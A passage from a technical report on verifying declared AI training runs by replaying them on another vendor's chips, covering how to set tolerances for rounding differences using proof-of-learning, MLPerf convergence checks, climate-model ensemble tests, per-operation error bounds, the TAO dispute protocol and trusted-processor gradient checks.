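According to MindStudio, most accuracy problems come from mismatched settings, library versions, data or model structure. Developers should rule these out before suspecting individual operations, and should also fix the random seeds, turn off dropout and data shuffling, and switch on deterministic mode. Even with the same seed, `torch.randn`, PyTorch's function for normally distributed random numbers, gives different values on Ascend and Nvidia chips. Huawei therefore recommends generating these numbers on the CPU and copying them to the accelerator. This would also let a prover and verifier use the same generator.

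MindSpore's *Large Model Precision Optimization Guide* describes how to find the source of a difference between PyTorch on a GPU and MindSpore on Ascend. The developer loads the same weights on both sides, feeds in the same data and makes these comparisons in order:

1. The loss at the first step. A large difference points to the forward pass.
2. The size of the gradient for each group of weights. If the first losses agree but the gradients don't, the fault is probably in the backward pass.
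3. The loss at the second step. If this is the first difference, the optimizer has probably updated the weights differently.

The guide suggests starting with a two-layer model on one chip, with a constant learning rate. This is a good way to test a port before an inspection. In the replay itself, the verifier has to keep the prover's full model and settings, including any that make comparison difficult.

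Huawei also has a tool for checking single operations. According to MindStudio's *Offline Precision Pre-check in PyTorch*, the tool builds a separate test for each PyTorch operation in an Ascend run, runs it on both an Ascend chip and a GPU, and compares each result with a high-precision calculation on a CPU. The comparison can show that an Ascend operation is less accurate than its GPU counterpart, even when neither result is exactly right.

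Reinforcement learning needs stricter checks because the model generates some of its own training data. MindStudio advises developers to investigate the program that generates the text if any of the first 20 tokens differ from the reference system's. In a long answer, a rounding difference between two honest runs could change a later token, and the runs would then train on different text. A prover would therefore have to save the generated text so that the verifier could use it in the replay.

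### The missing weight measurements

None of these comparisons reports the distance between the two sets of weights. The developers wanted equally good models, so it made sense to compare loss and benchmark scores. But very different weights can give nearly the same loss, as they did in the H200 runs, so the published losses and scores for Ling and MindVL can't show whether the weights on the two kinds of chip were close or almost unrelated.

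A verifier needs to know how far the weights on the two chips drift apart over a short segment of training. To measure this, an experimenter could take a checkpoint from the middle of a run, including the optimizer's state, and continue training from it on an Nvidia chip and an Ascend chip with the same data. After 1, 10 and 100 steps, the experimenter would record the distance between the two sets of weights and how far each had moved from the checkpoint. Both measurements are necessary because a gap that is tiny relative to the weights can be large relative to how much they changed during the segment. Repeating the runs on each chip would show how much of the gap came from ordinary run-to-run variation.

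The gap of 0.00025% after one step on the H200s is only a rough guide to the first-step gap between Nvidia and Ascend chips. That gap would probably be larger because the matrix units and kernels would differ too.

The Ling Team would be well placed to make the measurement at full scale because it has trained on several kinds of accelerator and, during the Ling-1T run, saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes in case of failure. A smaller version would take little compute. A complete run of one Modded-NanoGPT entry took 128 seconds on eight H100s and 257 seconds on eight Ascend 910Cs, and the code for both runs is public.

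## Setting a tolerance on checkpoints and loss curves

A verifier who cannot expect a bit-exact match has to decide how large a mismatch to accept. The null hypothesis is that the prover carried out the declared steps and the difference in chips accounts for the whole mismatch. The verifier rejects this hypothesis if the distance ‖W − W′‖ between the declared and replayed checkpoints exceeds the tolerance ε.

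The test gives a false alarm when an honest segment's distance exceeds ε, and a miss when a falsely declared segment's distance stays within ε. Raising ε reduces false alarms but increases misses. To choose ε, the parties first have to measure how far apart honest results on the two chips usually are, which is called calibration.

### The proof-of-learning rule

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the rule that Shavit later borrowed. One design goal was for verification to succeed even if the verifier's hardware differs from the prover's. Under the rule, the verifier first tests statistically whether the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. On average, one small image classifier failed this test after seven training steps, and a larger one failed after a single step.

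For each pass through the data, the verifier ranks the segments by how far the weights moved and replays only those where they moved most. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest updates tend to be small and that errors in a forged record would be easiest to detect in large updates. The verifier calibrates the tolerance in advance for the hardware, model, data, settings and segment length.

The raw distance between two sets of weights depends on how many weights the model has and how large they are, so Jia and colleagues divide it by a reference distance, d_ref, between two models with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights and batches. A result of 1 means the replay came no closer to the declared weights than an independently trained model would. The tolerance has to lie between the largest distance found when replaying an honest run and d_ref.

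They measured honest distances for ResNet-20 without separating a change of chip from ordinary run-to-run variation:

| Replay | Distance as a share of d_ref |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 |
| Whole run of 78,000 steps | 0.955 |
| Whole run, deterministic settings | 0.569 |

For the larger ResNet-50, deterministic settings brought no such improvement. These results are another reason to use short segments.

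However, d_ref is far too high an upper limit for short stretches, because few false declarations would move the weights anywhere near that far in 100 steps. Jia and colleagues also suggest setting the tolerance at about the average size of a few gradient updates. But a segment with one step missing ends up roughly one update away from the honest result, so it could pass.

A more useful unit is the distance the weights moved during the segment. If W₀ is the opening checkpoint, the relative gap is

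g = ‖W − W′‖ / ‖W′ − W₀‖

A prover who skipped the training and resubmitted the opening checkpoint would get g = 1. If a segment moves the weights by 0.01% of their overall size, even a tolerance of 0.02% of that size would accept this untrained checkpoint. The denominator of g uses the replayed weights because the prover could otherwise enlarge it by declaring weights that had moved further.

Later work showed that a prover can satisfy thresholds of this kind without training honestly. Researchers have since proposed several alternatives:

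- Choi and colleagues' 2023 procedure, the source of the "memorization" check that Baker and colleagues recommend, resists several of the known attacks. According to Srivastava and colleagues, it works only for supervised learning and assumes that a model temporarily overfits the data it has just seen, which may not always be true.
- Srivastava and colleagues' own method has the prover record rounding decisions, so that honest results match exactly and no tolerance is necessary.
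- Cryptographic proofs of training would let a verifier check the computation without repeating it. They are still very slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes for one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, on a batch of 16 images. Their own method took about 6 seconds on a similar task.

A distance test remains attractive because the prover has to do little beyond saving checkpoints.

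### False alarms across a thousand segments

If each honest segment has a probability α of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one among n segments is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ ≈ nα

An error rate of 1% per segment would produce about ten false alarms over 1,000 segments, and the chance of having none would be less than 1 in 20,000. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the whole inspection down to 1%, the error rate per segment, α, has to be about 10⁻⁵. The formula assumes that the segments are independent, but even if they are not, the chance of at least one false alarm in n segments is at most nα.

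Showing that a tolerance achieves this rate takes many honest replays. If the parties run N replays and none exceeds the tolerance, they can say with 95% confidence that α is below about 3/N. This is the rule of three, and Khattak and colleagues applied nearly the same formula to AMD's matrix units. To show that α is below 10⁻⁵, the parties need about 300,000 replays, or about 474,000 if one exceeds the tolerance.

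With segments of 100 steps, 300,000 replays amount to 30 million training steps, or 300 complete runs of 100,000 steps each, and the parties would need to do this on both kinds of chip. No one is going to calibrate a frontier model this way. Calibrating on smaller models would cost less, but the verifier would then have to assume that their gaps are a good guide to the large model's gaps.

The replays also need to cover a variety of models, data sets and kernels. Thousands of segments from the same run share all three, so they provide less evidence than the same number of segments from varied runs. If another model had a routing layer that was unusually sensitive to rounding, replaying these segments would not reveal it.

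Checking fewer segments makes calibration easier but gives the verifier fewer chances to find a false segment. For 100 segments, α can be 10⁻⁴, which takes about 30,000 honest replays to calibrate.

### Calibrating with fewer replays

One shortcut is to measure a few hundred gaps from honest runs, fit a curve to them, and use the curve to estimate how often much larger gaps would occur. This is risky because different curves can fit the common gaps equally well but give different estimates of how often the rare ones occur.

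If the natural logarithms of the honest gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, 1% of the gaps are more than twice the median, and 0.001% (the required false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵) are more than 3.6 times the median. The gaps beyond twice the median might instead follow a power law, in which gaps above a given size become 16 times rarer each time that size doubles. In that case, 1% would still exceed twice the median, but the tolerance would have to be about 11 times the median to reach the same false-alarm rate. A few hundred replays would include only a handful of gaps beyond twice the median, too few to tell the two curves apart.

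The near-ties in routing and the overflows described earlier make rare, large gaps likely in training. A curve fitted to the ordinary replays would not predict these gaps. Following the prover's recorded decisions in near-ties would remove some of them before calibration.

The other shortcut is to run a second check after an alarm before accusing the prover. The verifier replays all the segments on its own chips, then repeats only the flagged ones on the same type of chip the prover used. If the original run was deterministic, an honest segment will match bit for bit in the second replay, so the verifier doesn't need to calibrate a second tolerance.

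With this arrangement, the first tolerance can be much tighter. A false-alarm rate of 1% would send about ten of 1,000 honest segments to the second check, and the parties could establish that rate with about 300 honest replays. The verifier would need only a few of the other vendor's chips. But it would have to trust those chips, and it may be replaying on a different vendor's hardware because it has none it trusts. An exact software emulator could replace those chips.

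If the original run was not deterministic, the second check needs a tolerance too. The verifier cannot multiply the two false-alarm rates to get the combined rate, because a segment in which training is unusually unstable may fail both checks.

The benefit comes from the tighter tolerance on the first test. The second test does not itself reduce misses, because a false segment that passes the first test never reaches it.

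### How far false declarations move the weights

Whether any tolerance works depends on how the effect of a false declaration compares with the effect of changing chips. Srivastava and colleagues measured both for one kind of change. They trained pairs of models that differed either in the order of the training data or in the type of GPU, using Nvidia's A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. These are the average distances over ten pairs:

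| What differed | Distance between weights | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the data | 133.2 | 5.3 |
| Type of Nvidia GPU | 1.1 | 0.26 |

Changing the data order moved the weights about 120 times as far as changing the GPU, and the outputs about 20 times as far. These figures could come from either of the two models used in the other tests, an image classifier trained from scratch or a small language model (GPT-2) fine-tuned on Shakespeare.

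In the full-length H200 runs and in Jia and colleagues' whole-run replay, however, noise alone made models differ almost as much as independently trained ones. The factor of 120 depends on how long the hardware differences have had to grow and on how stable the training is, so a verifier cannot assume it will hold for another run.

Shuffling the data changes every batch, but a prover might make a false declaration much closer to the truth. We can roughly estimate the effect of smaller changes if we assume plain gradient descent, updates that mostly reflect which examples are in the batch, and segments short enough that differences don't grow.

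Suppose the prover secretly replaced a fraction f of the examples with others of a similar kind. If the gradients of individual examples vary with standard deviation σ, the average over a batch of B examples varies by about σ/√B. Replacing fB of those examples changes the average by about σ√(2f/B), which is √(2f) times as large. Replacing 1% of the data therefore shifts the result by about 14% of the distance the weights moved. Because of the square root, even replacing one example in 10,000 shifts it by 1.4%.

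For a segment of 100 steps, the same assumptions give:

| False declaration | Rough shift, as a share of the segment's movement |
|---|---|
| No training at all | 100% |
| 1% of examples replaced | 14% |
| One step missing | 10%, or 1% if all updates point the same way |
| Learning rate 1% higher than declared | 1% |

There is no reason to expect the shift from a false declaration (s) to point in the same direction as the gap between the chips (h), so the two combine roughly like the sides of a right-angled triangle, and the verifier measures about √(h² + s²). A shift half as large as the gap raises the total by only 12%, which is easy to miss.

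The result therefore depends heavily on h. Suppose the median gap between an Ascend run and its Nvidia replay is 1% of the segment's movement, and the tolerance is 3.6 times the gap, as in the bell-curve example. The verifier would catch the replaced data and probably the missing step, but not the wrong learning rate. If the gap were 10%, the tolerance would be 36%, and only the prover who had done no training would fail.

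No one has measured this number for Ascend and Nvidia, or for any other pair of vendors. The experiment proposed earlier would do so. Adding a few runs with a skipped step or some replaced data would measure, on the same scale, the shift these changes cause, and would show whether the rough estimates above hold for Adam and for large models.

The verifier can also add up the gaps from all the segments. If they point in random directions, their sum over 1,000 segments is only about 32 times the size of one gap. A prover who kept pushing the weights in one direction, staying just within the tolerance, would produce a sum up to 1,000 times the size of one push. But chips can have consistent biases too, such as the one from Nvidia's truncation, so the parties would have to measure both the average and the spread of the gaps in honest runs.

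### MLPerf's convergence check

Over a whole run, loss and other quality measures are easier to compare than weights. The MLPerf Training benchmark uses these measures to compare training runs on different vendors' chips.

The benchmark, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, measures how quickly a computer system can train a given model to a target quality. In its "closed" division, all entrants must use the same model, data processing and training method. An entrant could still gain an unfair advantage if its training reached the target with less data. The organizers therefore publish reference convergence points, which record how much training the standard version needs. Dell explains in a paper on its own entry that the organizers check entries against these points to catch any that converge faster than the reference.

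MLCommons' *Contributing* guide explains how to produce these reference points. Entrants must normally submit ten training runs, or three for the largest language model. Whoever prepares the benchmark runs the reference version with at least twice that many random seeds, in FP32 or BF16, at three or more batch sizes. The approved reference machines use Nvidia's A100, H100 or H200 or AMD's MI355X. The amount of training needed varies between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 10% of the mean. The rules also apply to AMD's chips, and AMD writes that entrants could adjust the batch size, learning rate and warm-up only in line with the reference points.

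*Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, a report by the GitHub user psyhtest, gives an example of the check. In 20 reference runs, an 8-billion-parameter language model needed an average of 215,040 training samples to converge, with a standard deviation of 11,977. The checker set the minimum at 206,333 samples, about 4% below the mean, so an entry that needed only 180,576 failed.

Three of the 20 reference runs reached the target after 196,608 samples, below the minimum of 206,333. The check allows this because it compares averages. If an honest entry averages ten runs with the same spread as the reference, its average would fall below the minimum roughly 1–3% of the time, depending on the uncertainty allowed for in the reference mean. That may be acceptable for a benchmark, where a failed check leads to a discussion, but it is at least 1,000 times the highest false-alarm rate that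 would be acceptable in an inspection of 1,000 segments.

The fixes proposed in the report were to slow the training, by lengthening the warm-up and adjusting the learning rate, or to submit new reference points. Both make sense if everyone wants a fair comparison and the reference may be out of date. An inspector could hardly offer a prover the same options. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* reports that, for some rounds of the benchmark, the organizers normalized the scores of entries that converged too quickly instead of rejecting them.

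The check also doesn't cover most of what a verifier needs to know. An entry that converges more slowly than the reference passes, because slow convergence gives no advantage in a speed competition. A dishonest prover could use different data or extra steps and adjust the settings until the number of samples looked normal. The method also needs several complete runs on each side, whereas replay was meant to save the verifier from doing even one.

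### The ensemble test for climate models

Climate scientists face a problem much like the verifier's when they move a simulation to a new computer. The new machine rounds differently, and because the simulated weather is chaotic, the small differences grow. For the Community Earth System Model, a large American climate model, researchers used to run simulations on the old and new setups, typically covering 400 simulated years, and have experts compare the results.

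Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, describe a much cheaper method:

1. On a trusted machine, run the model hundreds of times, changing the starting temperatures by about 10⁻¹⁴ each time.
2. Stop each run after a few simulated hours and average every output, such as rainfall, over the whole globe.
3. Combine the averages into principal components, which describe how the outputs normally vary together, and measure the spread of each component.
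4. Run the model three times on the new machine. A component fails if at least two of the three runs fall more than m standard deviations from its mean. The new machine fails if at least three components do.

The false-alarm rate follows from the bell curve. With m = 2, a single run falls outside the range with probability r = 0.0455. A component fails with probability

p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.006

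With 26 components, the chance that three or more fail is about 0.05%. The newest version of the climate model needs 130 components, which would raise the chance to about 4.5%. Price-Broncucia and colleagues therefore widened the range to m = 2.24, which lowers the theoretical chance to 0.2%.

In trials, the actual rate was about 0.5%, as intended, even with 1,800 runs on the trusted machine. The theoretical rate was set lower because the outputs don't follow the bell curve exactly and a limited number of runs gives imperfect estimates of the spread. If the theory is off by a factor of two or three at 0.2%, a verifier should be wary of relying on a similar curve at 0.001%.

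Tests on another atmospheric model, MPAS-A, show how well the method separates harmless changes from meaningful ones. Price-Broncucia and colleagues made 30 runs for each change and calculated what share of the possible groups of three failed. Switching compilers produced a failure rate of 0.17%, and using 96 processor cores instead of 36 produced 0.44%. Moving to a new cluster produced 0.10% with fused multiply-add turned off and 88.37% with it on, which was the new cluster's default.

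A verifier could adapt this method to replay across vendors by making 200 slightly different copies of an opening checkpoint, replaying the segment from each on Nvidia chips, and checking whether the declared result looks like one more member of the group. This would show how strongly that segment amplifies small disturbances, without requiring any Ascend chips. But random disturbances on one machine do not reproduce a systematic difference between two machines, so an honestly reported Ascend result could fall well outside the group, just as the correctly working new cluster's result did.

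The test also cannot show which of two setups is right. Price-Broncucia and colleagues present it as a way to tell whether two versions of a model are statistically distinguishable, and leave scientists to find out why. In climate science, the people who run the test also want to find the error.

Averaging over the globe discards much of the information. Price-Broncucia and colleagues accept this because it seems very difficult to make a "non-contrived" change to the atmospheric model that doesn't affect the averages. A cheating prover, however, would be looking for a contrived change. The test can also miss ordinary changes if they are small. When the experimenters altered four of MPAS-A's physical settings, the test generally detected changes only once they reached somewhere between 1% and 10%.

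Before an inspection, a verifier could still use an ensemble test to check that code ported to its own chips trains like the original. The prover would want a good port, which protects it from false accusations, but it would also want honest differences to look large, since this would widen the tolerance. The verifier should therefore calibrate the tolerance using runs that it controls or can repeat.

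## Setting a tolerance on each operation

The tolerances so far apply to results of many operations, after rounding differences have built up. A verifier can avoid this buildup by checking one operation at a time. The prover hands over the inputs and output of, say, one matrix multiplication from its run. The verifier repeats the multiplication on its own chip and compares the outputs. Because both chips use the same inputs, if the prover is honest, any difference comes from rounding inside that one operation.

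To check a whole training step, the verifier treats it as a chain of operations. On both chips, each operation takes as its input the output the prover declared for the previous one. The step passes if every operation stays within its tolerance and the chain leads from the declared starting weights to the declared final weights.

### A worst-case bound for a dot product

Suppose a chip computes a dot product, s = a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ, and follows the IEEE standard by rounding every result to the nearest value the format can represent. Each rounding multiplies the result by some factor 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. In FP32, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006.

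The chip rounds each product once when it multiplies, and again at every addition the product goes through, of which there are at most n − 1. Each product therefore picks up at most n factors of the form 1 + δ, and together these differ from 1 by at most nu/(1 − nu). If every product has the largest possible error, the computed sum ŝ satisfies

|ŝ − s| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × (|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|)

For n = 4,096, nu is 2¹² × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹², so the error is at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ times the sum of the absolute values of the products. If that sum is 100, the error is at most about 0.024. The bound holds for any order of addition, so the verifier doesn't need to know how the prover's kernel split up the addition. Rounding errors on two chips can have opposite signs, so the results of two honest runs can differ by up to twice the bound. If the verifier computes its result in 64-bit arithmetic, it can ignore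 its own error and allow only for the prover's.

The bound depends on the size of the products, not on the size of the result. If products with a total absolute value of 100 nearly cancel and leave 0.1, an error of 0.024 is 24% of the answer. A fixed percentage of the output is therefore a poor tolerance. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) demonstrated this on a kernel from the backward pass of a normalization layer. Correct versions of the kernel needed a tolerance of 0.00625 with ordinary random inputs, but 20 times as much, 0.125, with inputs close to zero.

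### Why typical errors are smaller

The worst case requires every rounding to go in the same direction. Normally some go up and others down, so they partly cancel, and the error grows roughly with √n instead of n. For 4,096 terms, that means 64 instead of 4,096. The corresponding bound is approximately

λ√n · u × (|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|)

where λ sets the margin of safety. Shi chooses λ = √(2 ln(8N/δ)), where N is the number of outputs and δ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm on any of them. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices gives about 17 million outputs. For a false-alarm probability of one in a million across all of them, λ is about 8, and the bound is still eight times tighter than the worst case.

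Actual errors are often smaller still. Higham and Mary show in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels* that even the square-root bound can overestimate the error when the data average close to zero, because the running total then stays small.

The square-root bound assumes that rounding errors behave at least approximately like independent random numbers. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) tested a bound of this type and found it up to 100 times tighter than the worst-case bound, but it failed for long sums of non-negative numbers. As the total in such a sum grows, many small terms in a row can round the same way. Shi's method can switch to worst-case bounds when the inputs make the randomness assumption doubtful.

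### Truncation and the final rounding

Matrix units often truncate instead of rounding to nearest, so their errors tend to point the same way and the square-root bound doesn't apply. For Nvidia's Tensor Cores, Shi uses a larger worst-case factor:

(n + 2n/b) × 2u

Here b is the number of products the unit adds at a time. The formula allows for a loss of up to 2u times the sum of absolute products from each product, each running total that the unit shifts, and each final truncation. Shi's tests gave b = 8 for the A100 and b = 16 for a Blackwell workstation card. The table compares the bounds for 4,096 products and an FP32 total.

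| Type of bound | Largest accepted error, as a share of the sum of absolute products |
|---|---|
| Round to nearest, worst case | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Round to nearest, square-root version with λ = 8 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Truncation, 16 products at a time | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Truncation, 8 products at a time | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Nobody has published a value of b for Huawei's Cube unit, or shown that the unit truncates in this way. The closest measurements come from Gao, Hua and Chen (*V-ABFT*, 2026), who wanted to detect hardware faults in matrix multiplication. They calculated each row sum of the result in two ways, by adding up the row and by multiplying the first matrix by the row sums of the second. Without a fault, the two answers should differ only through rounding.

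For BF16 and FP16, the largest differences were about the same on an Ascend 910B as on an Nvidia H100, and Gao and colleagues recommend the same tolerances for both chips, 0.8% for BF16 and 0.1% for FP16. For FP32, the Ascend needed a much larger tolerance. Their formulas give 0.0004% for the Ascend at a matrix size of 4,096, compared with 0.00004% for the H100. These figures come from comparing each chip with itself, so they don't measure how far apart the two chips' results are. But they suggest that an FP32 tolerance based only on Nvidia measurements could be too tight for an honest Ascend run.

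The BF16 allowances match because the final rounding to BF16 adds more error than all the arithmetic inside the matrix unit. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking the FP32 total before this rounding would be about 1,000 times as sensitive. Ordinary kernels don't save that total, but Shi proposes a test that recovers some of the lost sensitivity. The verifier calculates the sum in high precision, finds the range in which an honest FP32 total could lie, and rounds both ends to BF16. The prover's output has to fall between the two rounded values.

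For example, 1 and 1.0078 are neighboring BF16 numbers. If the exact sum is 1.0010 and the honest error is at most 0.0005, everything from 1.0005 to 1.0015 rounds to 1, so the verifier accepts only 1. If the exact sum is 1.0040, close to the midpoint, the verifier accepts either value. A verifier who only compared two chips' BF16 outputs would have to accept a difference of one BF16 step for every result.

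For this test, the prover has to declare every point at which its kernels round to a shorter format. A split-K kernel that stores its partial sums in BF16 rounds more often than one that keeps them in FP32, and the verifier's range has to allow for the extra rounding. Shi tested the method on 13 operations on two Nvidia GPUs. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each GPU. On the Blackwell card, it caught 116 of 124 deliberately introduced faults, while four sets of fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83. But the faults were programming errors, and a dishonest prover would choose deviations that are harder to detect.

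### Thresholds measured on real chips

The parties can set a tolerance by running correct kernels many times and measuring how large the errors get, rather than deriving it from theory. Sarkar (2026) did this on an Nvidia RTX 3060 in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*. For each operation and number format, Sarkar found the largest error in each correct run and set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those values.

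The resulting tolerances were usually far tighter than the ones programmers had picked by hand. For attention in FP16, the tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. Across seven faulty kernels, the check detected the fault in 82.4% of test cases, up from 73.2%. False alarms rose from none to 20 in 1,882 correct cases, or 1.1%.

A 1.1% false alarm rate is manageable for a programmer, who can look into each alarm. But a training step contains thousands of operations, and at that rate 5,000 correctly run operations would produce about 55 false alarms. A verifier would need a much wider margin than Sarkar's. Sarkar also didn't measure whether the errors change between GPU generations, let alone between vendors.

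### How TAO narrows a dispute to one operation

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, use both theoretical bounds and measured thresholds in a procedure for outsourced computing. A customer pays a company to run a publicly available model and wants to be sure that the company didn't substitute a cheaper one. The company is the prover, and anyone with similar hardware can act as the verifier. The procedure works as follows:

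1. The model's owner commits to the weights and to the graph, which lists the operations and the connections between them. The commitments use Merkle trees, which are arranged so that anyone can check a single item against one short hash without seeing the rest.
2. The owner calibrates thresholds by running the same inputs on several types of GPU and comparing the output of each operation for every pair of GPUs. For each operation, the owner records how the differences are distributed, from the 1st percentile to the maximum. The threshold at each percentile is three times the highest value found for any pair and input. The owner commits to these thresholds too.
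3. The prover runs the model and commits to the input and output, along with the chip type, kernel versions and number formats. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands.
4. A verifier whose own result differs by more than the thresholds can open a dispute. The prover divides the graph into consecutive parts and commits to the values that pass between them. The verifier reruns the parts and picks the first one whose output is outside the thresholds. They divide that part again, and continue until a single operation is left, whose inputs both sides accept.
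5. If the prover's output for that operation is outside the theoretical bound, the prover loses. Otherwise, members of a committee repeat the operation and vote on whether the output is within the measured thresholds. The outcome is reliable only if most of the committee is honest.

The theoretical check is cheap and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, but it is loose. The committee vote is stricter and costs more.

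Yao and colleagues tested the procedure on four models: the image classifier ResNet-152, the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5. They calibrated the thresholds on four Nvidia GPUs, the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. The models' graphs had 1,000 to 5,000 operations. The parties split the disputed part in two each round and needed 11 to 13 rounds to reach a single operation. This took the verifier 0.39 to 1.24 times the arithmetic of running the model once.

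In the two language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. To see how much a dishonest prover could exploit this gap, Yao and colleagues simulated attempts to change a model's answer while keeping every operation within its tolerance. They tested every model except Stable Diffusion. The table shows the highest success rates.

| Tolerance | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
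|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Square-root bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Worst-case bound | 0% | 58.6% | 12.6% |

The measured thresholds held even when Yao and colleagues tripled them. The worst-case bound was much too loose for the language models. It let each operation deviate only slightly, but in a model with thousands of operations, a prover can sometimes change the final answer by coordinating many small deviations.

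None of the 1,000 honest runs led to a dispute. By the rule of three, this shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.3% per run, which is not low enough for an inspection of 1,000 segments.

### From inference to cross-vendor training

Yao and colleagues ran everything in FP32, with the shorter TF32 format turned off, and assumed standard IEEE rounding. Large training runs do most of their arithmetic in BF16 or FP8 on matrix units, which don't follow that standard, so neither TAO's theoretical bounds nor its measured thresholds would apply to an Ascend run replayed on Nvidia chips.

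Yao and colleagues expect the procedure to also work on TPUs and other accelerators if the parties calibrate separate thresholds for each combination of hardware and software. They warn that a new chip, kernel or library version can push honest results outside the old thresholds, which would cause disputes until the parties update the thresholds.

Calibrating single operations is much more practical than calibrating whole segments. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Ascend 910B2 running at full speed would finish in less than half a millisecond, so 300,000 repetitions would take about two minutes. But the verifier would also make far more comparisons. If it checked 1,000 steps of 10,000 operations each, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in a billion per operation to keep the chance of any false alarm to 1%. Demonstrating that rate would take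 about three billion honest trials, or 13 days on one chip. That is feasible, but the parties would have to repeat it for each important kernel and matrix shape, preferably with inputs from real training runs.

The backward pass needs its own calibration because its sums have different lengths and more cancellation than those in the forward pass. The gradient of a weight is a sum over all the tokens in a batch. With 65,536 tokens on one chip, the worst-case bound on rounding error is about 0.4% of the sum of absolute products. If the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, this bound can be larger than the gradient, and a dishonest prover could choose the gradient's sign. This matters most at the start of training, when Adam turns a tiny gradient into a nearly full-sized update.

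Some other parts of training become easier to check. Adam's update for each weight takes only a few calculations, so two chips given the same gradient and running averages should agree very closely. Choosing the experts for a token only involves comparing scores, which requires no rounding, so two chips given the prover's declared scores should choose the same experts. The parties need a rule for exact ties, and TAO already allows one. The verifier still has to check the operation that produced the scores.

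Checking each operation requires the intermediate values, which training software normally discards after use. If a step processes 4 million tokens, storing one list of 4,096 BF16 numbers for each token takes about 33 gigabytes. Storing 1,000 such lists per token would take 33 terabytes for one step, about ten times the size of a full checkpoint of China Telecom's 285-billion-parameter model.

As with checkpoints, a prover with deterministic kernels could rerun the chosen step when the verifier asks, and commit to the intermediate values then. The prover could not simply invent convenient values, because the rerun must end at the weights it committed to during training. If the original run wasn't deterministic, the prover would have to save the intermediate values during training, which is realistic only for a few steps chosen in advance.

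Yao and colleagues suggest extending TAO to training by finding the earliest disputed step and then narrowing the dispute within that step. They haven't tested this. Their attack experiments covered only single runs of finished models, so those experiments don't show how far small deviations could build up over many training steps.

### Checking each step's gradient on a trusted processor

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this accumulation by comparing the whole gradient once per step, which requires far less data than checking every operation. One FP32 gradient for China Telecom's model would take up 1.1 terabytes.

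Their system checks differentially private training, which limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. Because the noise makes the model less accurate, a company has a reason to leave the noise out. In the experiments, an untrusted Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 computed the gradients. A trusted execution environment on an AMD processor, a protected area that the company can't tamper with, held the official weights, added the noise and updated the model.

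The trusted processor randomly selected gradients to check after receiving them, usually with a probability of 10%, and recomputed those from the same weights and data. This is the closest published example of checking one vendor's training chip with another vendor's processor. However, the second processor was a CPU, and the models were small: an image classifier and versions of the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2. For the language models, the system trained only a small set of added weights.

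Most honest differences were tiny, but a few were about ten times as large. Those typically occurred when the gradient of one example was close to the clipping limit, the largest size the method allows, so that a rounding difference changed how much the software scaled it down. A single tolerance would either reject these honest steps or give a cheating GPU too much room on all the others. Ge and colleagues therefore sort the checked steps into three groups:

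- If the difference is small, the step passes, but the processor adds the difference to a running total.
- If it is larger, the processor recomputes the gradient in 64-bit arithmetic. The step passes if the GPU's gradient is close enough to this more accurate one, and the processor counts how often this happens.
- If the difference is still too large, the processor stops the run. It also stops the run if the total or the count reaches its limit.

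These limits greatly reduce the deviation a cheater can build up within the tolerance. Without them, a cheater whose results stayed just inside the outer tolerance every time could build up a deviation equal to 168 gradients of the maximum size over a RoBERTa run of 14,210 steps. With them, Ge and colleagues calculate that a deviation of more than 5.5 such gradients would have at most a 5% chance of escaping detection. For GPT-2, the threshold is 9.5 gradients.

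To calibrate the limits, Ge and colleagues first made 32 honest runs on one pair of processors to see how the results differed. They then made honest pilot runs on the pair they planned to use, set all the final limits, and tested them on one new language-model run, which passed easily. For the other model families, they checked the limits only against the runs they had used to set them.

The results varied widely between models on the same hardware. Judging from the calibration figures, the average honest difference was at most about 0.003% of the clipping limit for RoBERTa, but could have been as high as 0.08% in one of the GPT-2 runs. The margin was also thin in the GPT-2 runs, where differences 30% larger would have pushed the estimated false-alarm rate above the target of one in 1,000 runs.

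Ge and colleagues require a new calibration for each GPU family and whenever the trusted processor's software changes. When the GPU's training software changes, they first test whether the old limits still fit. For a replay between Ascend and Nvidia chips, a new version of CANN or CUDA could therefore require at least another round of honest test runs.

On the language tasks, checking 10% of the steps made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower, while running everything on the trusted processor would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long. A CPU would be too slow to check a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so a verifier at that scale would need accelerators. The limits would then have to allow for rounding on both the verifier's chips and the chips being checked.

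## Reproducing the other chip's rounding exactly

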